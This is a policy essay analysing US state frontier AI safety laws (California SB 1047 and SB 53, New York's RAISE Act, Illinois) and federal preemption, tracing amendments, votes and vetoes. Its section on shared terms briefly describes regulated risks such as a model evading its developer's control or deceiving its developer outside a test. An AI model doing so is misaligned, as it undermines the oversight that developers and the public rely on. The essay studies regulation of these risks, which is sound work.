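# Would US States Enact Substantive Frontier AI Safety Mandates Without Federal Preemption?

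## State frontier AI laws and what federal preemption would remove

Frontier AI laws apply to companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Three US states have passed such laws, California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has passed none, although by September 2026 its members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

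Under some federal proposals, Congress would set national rules for frontier developers, and in exchange the states would lose the power to legislate on the same matter. This is called a preemption trade, because preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state AI laws. Whether such a trade improves safety depends on what the states would otherwise have done.

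State law matters here because a rule in one large state reaches developers everywhere, mostly for economic reasons. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, describe model development as a national market because research and data centers have high upfront costs, each extra customer costs little, and all customers get much the same product. A separate model for Illinois makes little sense in such a market. New York's statute also covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in the state, so it applies to a California company with customers in Manhattan. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws together amount to "a de facto national compliance standard". Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, wanted roughly that. The Daily Herald reported that he said at the signing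 that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling.

State laws most reliably reach beyond state borders when they require developers to publish documents, since anyone in Texas can read a document published under California law. The effect is less certain for limits on release, because a developer could in principle keep a model out of one state and sell it in the other 49, though this would be expensive.

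### Terms the three laws share

*California SB 53* (2025; AGORA copy), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (State Senate text) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (General Assembly text) use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large developers have the heaviest duties, but smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

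Catastrophic risk has a precise and rather narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
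- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not cover a model that gives harmful medical advice to a million people, one at a time, or a model that discriminates in hiring.

A safety framework ("frontier AI framework" in the statutes) is a document describing how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the security of the model's weights and the risks of using a model internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, a death or injury after a loss of control of a model, and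 a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

### Five levels of obligation

State AI bills differ greatly in how much they demand, so it helps to sort their duties into five levels rather than judge them all together.

1. Publish. The developer must disclose something. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must post a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments.
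2. Keep published commitments. SB 53 also obliges a large developer to comply with its own safety framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it does not. The developer still decides what the framework promises.
3. Submit to outside verification. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.
4. Meet a standard of conduct. The law sets the standard, whatever the developer has promised. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred the deployment of a model that created an "unreasonable" risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer would have applied that test itself and defended its judgment afterwards if the state challenged it.
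5. Obey state limits or halts. The statute or an official fixes the line, and the developer's own view of what is reasonable no longer decides the matter. An order to withdraw a model would be an example. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a relative of this duty: developers would have had to build in the means to shut a model down completely.

A requirement to publish is plainly a disclosure mandate. Standards of conduct and state-ordered halts are plainly substantive mandates, because they govern what a developer must or may not do regardless of what it has published. California's legislators drew this boundary themselves in 2025. In SB 53's opening findings, they declared an intent "to create more transparency" and added that safety would also depend in part on developers taking due care. They then made transparency a set of enforceable duties but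 left due care in the findings.

Sources differ on whether an audit requirement counts as a substantive mandate. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote that the frontier bills then pending in three states would impose transparency "without creating new substantive rules". Yet Michigan's bill required an annual third-party audit, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) had noted in *The State of State AI Law*. A year later, lawyers gave the audit duty in Illinois's law more weight. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it "a significant step further" than the other states' laws, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats it as a move from transparency to verification.

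The statute supports both readings. The developer must hire an outside auditor, give the auditor unredacted material and accept an examination of its internal controls, whatever its framework promises. But the auditor checks compliance with the framework and disclosure duties, and the law does not require the auditor to test the model itself. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework can therefore pass. An audit makes compliance with the lower two levels harder to fake, but it does not set a standard for how safe a model has to be. Audit mandates need a separate answer because counting them as substantive would overstate how far states have gone, while counting them as mere disclosure would leave out a real increase in what developers must submit to.

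### How a state bill becomes law, and where it can fail

In outline, a member introduces a bill, one or more committees consider it, the full chamber votes, the other chamber repeats the process, and the governor signs or vetoes it. SB 53 is an ordinary example. It was introduced in the California Senate on January 7, 2025, passed there on May 28, passed the Assembly on September 12 and became law on September 29, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

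A bill can change a lot between those dates. Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, proposed its main transparency requirements only in July, after the Senate's first vote, and Phillips-Robins and Singer pointed out at the time that the bill still had to pass several committees and both full chambers. Many bills fail in committee with little notice, because a bill that never gets a committee vote usually never reaches the floor. Members also trade away provisions in committee to win votes. A bill that reaches the floor can be voted down, or the two chambers can fail to agree on one text.

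The governor can veto a bill that passes both chambers, as happened with California's SB 1047. Legislators can override a veto, but in California and New York that takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

New York's governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes to it, a process called a chapter amendment. The RAISE Act followed this process. Lawmakers approved it in June 2025, and the governor had until the end of the year to act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. In a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement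 with the legislature. The law firm Davis Polk describes the passage of the agreed amendments as a condition of her approval. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article that the original bill had added to New York law. So a bill can pass both chambers and be signed by the governor, and still not be the law that developers must eventually follow. A count of bills that legislatures have passed will overstate what states are willing to impose unless it also tracks amendments made after signing.

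### Express and implied preemption, floors and ceilings

Congress can displace state laws because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law supreme over them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express preemption, in which a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces, from implied preemption, in which a court infers the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. Congress used express preemption in 1978, when it barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services.

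Courts infer preemption when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state rules, as with nuclear safety (field preemption). They also infer it when no one could obey both the federal and the state law. The Supreme Court gave the example of a federal law that forbids selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that forbids selling those with less than 8%. A state law can also be preempted because it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, even where a company could comply with both laws.

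That last ground affects whether a federal rule is only a minimum that states may add to (a floor) or also a maximum that preempts stricter state rules (a ceiling). In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a plaintiff argued under state law that a car without a driver's airbag was negligently designed. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claim because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice among safety devices. In 2011, the Court let a similar claim about rear seatbelts proceed because giving manufacturers a choice of seatbelt had not been an important federal objective.

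Suppose Congress required large frontier developers only to publish a safety framework. Illinois could keep its audits and California could later add a standard of conduct if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. If the federal text didn't specify which it was, the states' authority would remain uncertain, because a court can find implied preemption even where a statute's express preemption clause does not cover the state law. Congress can reduce this uncertainty with a savings clause, which protects named kinds of state law.

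The states have already chosen to defer to federal standards in some cases. California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is equivalent or stricter. Illinois has a similar provision for its whole act, but it applies only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

Experts disagree about how much state law a 2026 House bill would preempt. The analyst Charlie Bullock called its preemption clause "sweeping", while the essay *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* describes it as extremely narrow. The White House's aims are clearer. According to Just Security, it mainly wants to remove state laws that require frontier developers to report on safety and that create potential liability for catastrophic harm.

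### The attempts of 2025

Congress considered preempting state AI laws twice in 2025, and neither proposal offered federal rules in exchange. The first, Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the year's large tax and spending bill, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, stresses that the provision supplied no federal oversight to replace what it removed. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, as Alvarez (2025) recounts in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill on July 1, 2025.

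That vote does not show support for frontier safety laws. No state had one in force at the time, and the moratorium would have affected most state AI laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that in 2024 alone, 22 states passed laws against AI-generated sexual imagery and 17 passed laws on AI in political advertising. Senators could have opposed the moratorium to protect laws like these without considering frontier models.

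In November 2025, House Republican leaders again sought preemption, planning to add it to the must-pass annual defense policy bill, and President Trump publicly called for a uniform national policy (MultiState, *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*). An analyst at the Institute for Law & AI thought the effort was unlikely to succeed, and Congress passed the bill without the preemption language.

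Banning state AI laws without setting federal rules also has a legal problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field; it must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors. Congress has also usually replaced the state rules it removed. Both considerations favor offering federal rules in exchange for preemption, as the 2026 drafts did.

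### Why a trade needs a counterfactual baseline

To judge a trade of preemption for a federal standard, the standard should be compared with what states would enact and enforce if Congress did not preempt them. This counterfactual baseline includes existing state laws, plus future laws weighted by how likely they are to pass, avoid a veto and be enforced.

Two easier comparisons are misleading. Comparing the federal bill with no regulation at all makes a federal duty to publish safety frameworks look like a gain, even though California law already imposes that duty on large developers. Congress would add little and might remove Illinois's audits. Almost every trade looks bad when the federal bill is compared with the most ambitious bill any state legislator has introduced, including a trade that gives up a standard of conduct no governor would have signed into law.

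The effect of preemption also depends on how long it lasts. The bipartisan House draft covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have displaced state laws for three years, so what it would have removed depends on what states would do in that time. Judging a permanent override requires a much longer and less reliable forecast.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that up to June 2026 the heaviest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. Taken alone, that record suggests that without preemption states would require a good deal of disclosure and set few or no standards of conduct. But political conditions can shift quickly. CSIS also reports that in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the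 release of its Mythos model over its ability to find software vulnerabilities, a White House opposed to AI regulation briefly explored reviewing the most capable models before release. Similar concerns can change state legislators' minds too.

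## The veto of California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September, was the most demanding of those failed proposals. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. The legislature passed it with a standard of conduct still in it, so its failure bears directly on what states would do without federal preemption.

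### What the bill required

The version of SB 1047 that both chambers passed covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage also counted if they resulted from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from criminal conduct by a model acting with little supervision. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which made it more open-ended than the one in today's three state laws.

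Most of the paperwork SB 1047 required resembles what those laws now require. Developers would have had to publish a redacted safety and security protocol (an earlier name for a safety framework) and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, both first-level duties. They would also have had to follow the protocol as written, a second-level duty. Annual independent audits, a third-level requirement, would have begun in 2026. These audits would have gone further than the ones Illinois later adopted, because the auditor would also have assessed whether the developer met the state's standard of conduct.

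That standard, at the fourth level, was the core of the bill. It required a developer to take reasonable care to keep its models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If such a risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it, even internally, for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models.

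Operators of large computing clusters also had fourth-level duties. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity and means of payment, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the computing involved. These duties applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which could in theory finish a 10^26-operation training run in about twelve days.

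SB 1047's shutdown requirement came closest to the fifth level. Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to stop the training and shut down every copy under its control. But the developer's own protocol would have set the conditions for a shutdown, and state officials would have had to go to court to force one. The requirement didn't cover copies outside the developer's control, such as published weights that others had downloaded.

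SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue over any violation. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer that broke its protocol without causing harm or an imminent threat would have risked an injunction but not these penalties. In this respect SB 1047 was weaker than SB 53, which does penalize such breaches.

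### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener had already conceded a good deal by then. Earlier versions of the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state seek penalties where no harm had occurred. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, attributes the changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, so they can't be credited to or blamed on any single company. But a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23 allows one developer's requests to be compared with the result.

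| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing agency inherited its main powers |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Adopted in part: penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions remained available for any violation |
| Require a protocol without prescribing or enforcing its contents | Not adopted |
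| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove customer checks by computing clusters | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Not adopted |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Not adopted |

Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Under the new wording, a developer only had to act as a reasonable person would in its position, the usual test in negligence law. Other amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, where previously they would have sent them to the regulator, and the state's rules for auditors became binding.

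The fourth-level duties survived all of this in a weaker form. Legislators declined Anthropic's request to let developers decide what a protocol contains. What California's legislature did in 2024 doesn't fit the later pattern of dropping conduct rules before final passage and keeping disclosure rules.

### Supporters, opponents and the votes

The amendments brought Anthropic close to supporting the bill. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain of this. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred. It also doubted that Congress would act in time.

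OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of the same date. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because weapons risks are a matter of national security, and that SB 1047 would push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, though the letter did object to state bodies overseeing such risks. It proposed no change to what developers would have to do, and a softer standard of care would not have answered an objection to state regulation itself.

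Google and Meta also raised concerns with Wiener, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. NetChoice's coalition letter, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), acknowledged the amendments but still asked for a veto, arguing that the bill regulated model development instead of misuse.

Some of the opposition was especially awkward for Newsom because it came from fellow Democrats. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to him on August 15, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed the bill. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, told the Assembly's Speaker that the amended bill should still not pass. They argued that the standards and tests it relied on were underdeveloped, and that California could not stop someone in another state from releasing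 an open model that Californians would then download. They said they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against preemption, but thought the state should defer to Congress on this issue. They supported the whistleblower protections and praised the new public reporting duties, so they objected much less to disclosure than to the bill's conduct rules.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes a statement in which Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth".

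In May, the Senate passed an earlier, stricter version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly passed the weakened bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. (Wiener's office had announced 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, before the final record.) Opposition in the Senate grew even though the bill had been weakened, probably because the companies and members of Congress had by then argued against it.

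### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by size, ignored how people would use them, and lacked a basis in evidence. He also rejected two common arguments against state action, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

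Newsom objected that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public false comfort. Taken alone, this objection calls for a broader bill that covers small models too. The EU's AI Act offers one way to do this. According to CSIS, it has a lower computing threshold and lets European officials designate smaller models individually.

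The bill's text partly supports him. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the computing threshold every year, so that threshold was less rigid than critics claimed. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have been adjusted only for inflation, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model trained from scratch for less than that.

The same objection can also support a weaker bill. Newsom added that the law might curtail innovation, and if small models can be dangerous anyway, strict duties on large ones add less safety to justify that risk. This argument is reasonable but depends on small models being comparably dangerous, and Newsom wrote only that they "may emerge" as such. The model that most alarmed Washington in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, came from a frontier developer.

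Newsom's later conduct is a reason to doubt his stated objection to SB 1047's size threshold. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also selects models and companies by size, and he did not insist that it cover smaller models. He may have thought a size threshold acceptable in a law that mainly requires disclosure and gives the public less assurance of safety.

The second objection, about use, was that SB 1047 applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was deployed in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. The objection makes sense for a law about hiring or medical decisions, where the harm depends on the setting, but it suits catastrophic misuse less well. A person seeking help with a biological weapon can ask the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use to draft emails, and a law limited to high-risk settings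 would not cover that conversation. The bill did burden the model as a whole, but its standard of care concerned critical harms, not the quality of ordinary answers.

The third objection is the strongest. Newsom wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading, and he commissioned an expert report after the veto. In 2024 even companies with safety frameworks had little experience of using them. Anthropic's chief executive had spent months helping to refine its policy, but the company had told legislators that it found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product launch. A state standard written then could easily have made poor practices a legal requirement.

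One response to this objection is that the amended bill left each developer to write its own protocol, and that a duty of reasonable care adapts as industry practice improves. The objection also weakens with time. Anthropic suggested in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, or between August 2026 and August 2027. Later governors could keep repeating the objection, because Newsom never specified how much evidence would be enough, but he presented it as a reason to wait.

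### Two readings of the veto

One reading is that California's politics cannot produce a law like SB 1047. The state's economy depends heavily on the companies the law would regulate, and Newsom opens his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Any governor would face the same companies and probably the same warnings that they will leave. Wiener's concessions did not win over OpenAI, the NetChoice coalition or the two House Democrats who wrote again after the amendments. The legislature did not override the veto either. It has only 60 calendar days, excluding joint recesses, to consider a veto (California State Assembly, 2024), and the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* is that consideration of the veto was pending.

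The veto can also be read as one governor's decision, at one moment, to reject a bill that clear majorities supported. Newsom did not oppose AI legislation in general. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent him that session, and he wrote that he had signed more than a dozen in the preceding 30 days. His strongest reason for the veto was about timing. His last term ends in January 2027, and a successor who accepted the bill's premises could sign something similar even if no legislator changed position.

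The second reading fits the votes better, at least for the legislature. Its members passed a standard of conduct and a release ban over the objections of leading AI companies and prominent members of their own party, so such a bill can get through both chambers. The votes may overstate their commitment, though. A legislator who expects a veto risks little by supporting a bill, since no company would have to comply with it. The roll call doesn't show how many of the 48 Assembly members would have voted yes if the legislature's decision had been final.

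The main obstacle was the governor's consent, since overriding a veto would have been hard. An override needs 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. The bill's final vote in the Senate met that threshold, but its final vote in the Assembly fell six short. Unless support in the Assembly grows, a similar bill will need a governor willing to let it become law, and a single veto gives almost no basis for estimating how often California will elect such a governor.

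The veto also does not show which provision led Newsom to reject the bill. A California governor must sign or veto a policy bill as a whole, and SB 1047 combined a duty of reasonable care with audits, customer checks at computing clusters and a shutdown capability. In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill's scope and the evidence behind it but did not single out any of these provisions. Later frontier bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan omitted the shutdown duty, which CSIS counts among SB 1047's most controversial provisions. It is therefore unclear whether Newsom would have signed a bill with only the duty of reasonable care.

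Congress has not passed a frontier AI law in the more than two years since the veto, although some opponents of SB 1047 wanted it to act instead of California. In a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then asked members of Congress who had sought the veto to lead on the parts of the bill they had supported, as MacKenzie described in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

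## What was removed from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In 2025 legislators in California and New York tried again, and both states enacted laws that mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Earlier versions were stricter. For about seven weeks, California's SB 53 also required audits. In New York, both chambers passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from deploying models with an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Whether legislators or governors removed these requirements matters for forecasting what states would do without preemption, because a new governor may not share a predecessor's objections.

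### The California Report and SB 53's audit duty

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, quotes the report at length. The experts did not endorse any bill. They wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risk, and supported incident reporting, broader whistleblower protection and independent risk assessment.

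The report argued that disclosure can reveal only what developers know, and that developers alone do not understand the risks of such a new technology well enough. Outside assessors have no commercial ties to the company and can draw on many more people. But people who commented on a draft warned that evaluators had no agreed standards and struggled to get access to models.

Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report in July. When the Senate approved the bill 37 to 0 in May, it mainly concerned whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. On July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee added annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing market time to develop. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and identified any part too unclear to check. These audits were narrower than the experts had argued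 for, because the auditors would not have assessed the model's risks themselves.

The committee approved the bill 9 to 0 despite renewed objections from the tech industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), though the committee later gave the count as 10 to 0. One of the committee's arguments for audits was that New York's legislature had just passed them, but it was relying on an outdated text. New York's legislators had already removed the audit requirement.

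| Provision of SB 53 | Bill of July 8, 2025 | With July 16 amendments | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write, implement and publish | Same, with capability thresholds | Write, implement, comply with and publish |
| Third-party audit | None | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10 million, for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million per violation |
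| Revenue threshold for main duties | None | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
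| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |

### What California cut in September

Legislators removed the audit duty in amendments of September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on September 11, lists the removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise attributed the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying. A lack of evidence, Newsom's strongest objection to SB 1047, does not explain the removal well, because the experts he chose had supported outside assessment. The 2030 start date for audits was also a reasonable answer to the shortage of auditors.

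Some less visible cuts may matter as much. The July amendments would have required a developer to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, publish its reasons for releasing each model, and disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies it controlled. The final law requires none of this. It also requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then the report is much less useful as a warning.

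The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but penalties for ordinary noncompliance could be heavier under the final law. The July version of the bill reserved the top penalty for developers that repeatedly and knowingly created a danger. It capped the penalty for a knowing violation that endangered nobody at $100,000, and it gave a company that had unknowingly published a document late 30 days to correct the violation. The final law allows up to $1 million for any of these violations, depending on severity, with no grace period.

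The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further, and complained in a joint letter about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The California Report had likewise cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The committee had nonetheless added a revenue threshold to spare startups, and the September amendments raised it.

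Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support. The committee's list doesn't include OpenAI, Google or Meta as supporters or opponents, though trade associations may have spoken for them.

The Assembly passed the final bill 59 to 7 and the Senate agreed 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Both votes were large enough to override a veto. SB 1047 had received only 48 votes in the Assembly, so dropping the standard of conduct probably won over some members, although the 2024 election had also changed the membership. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 and praised its "commonsense guardrails" in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In his signing statement, he also presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s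 SB 53*.

Legislators removed SB 53's audit requirement before either chamber voted on the version that contained it, so Newsom never had to decide whether to accept it. They may have removed it partly to secure his signature, but the committee mentions only the opposition's concerns.

### The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed

New York's first bill was much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, combined a standard of conduct with annual audits and whistleblower protections. The audits would have started almost immediately, and developers would have had to publish the results with redactions.

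New York legislators removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before they voted on it in June. The version that both chambers passed, print 6953-B of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no audit requirement, so the governor did not remove it, although CSIS dates the removal to the signing stage.

New York legislators also changed the RAISE Act's penalties. The March bill capped them at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. The June version replaced these percentages with $10 million and $30 million. The old and new caps are equal for a developer that has spent $200 million, so the change lowered the maximum for companies that had spent more, and the leading companies' spending was growing quickly.

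The standard of conduct remained, with two requirements. A large developer had to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through serious criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

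"Deploy" included a company's own use of a model for anything beyond development, evaluation and legal compliance, so a developer could not have avoided the prohibition by keeping a dangerous model in-house. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction as well as a penalty. But the bill didn't define an unreasonable risk or an appropriate safeguard, whereas SB 1047 had at least listed factors for a court to consider.

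### Hochul's replacement

Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after tech industry lobbying. She signed it in December on condition that legislators replace it with a milder version.

Legislators introduced the amendments on January 6, 2026, and the second chamber passed them on March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState observed that much of the new text came from California's law. By its own terms, the June version took effect on March 19, 90 days after Hochul signed it. On March 27 she signed the replacement, which moved the start date to January 1, 2027, so the bar on risky deployments may technically have been in force for about a week.

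| Provision of the RAISE Act | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on deploying a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to implement appropriate safeguards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual third-party audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | No |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
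| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
| Injunctions under the act | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Threshold for main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in revenue |
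| Dedicated oversight office | No | No | Yes |

The amendments, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, treat due care as SB 53 does, mentioning it only in the opening findings.

Switching from computing cost to revenue also changes who has to comply. A company that spends a billion dollars on training but has little revenue is now exempt from the main duties, though the June version would have covered it. The June version also covered smaller models made by distillation, or training on a larger model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final law dropped that provision but added some duties for smaller frontier developers, who had none under the June version.

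### What New York kept and added

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. Both states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but it now applies to fewer events than it did in the June version of the bill. That version covered stolen weights, unauthorized use of a model, critical failures of safety controls and models acting on their own initiative, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's narrower definition, so neither state requires a developer to report the theft of its weights if nobody was hurt.

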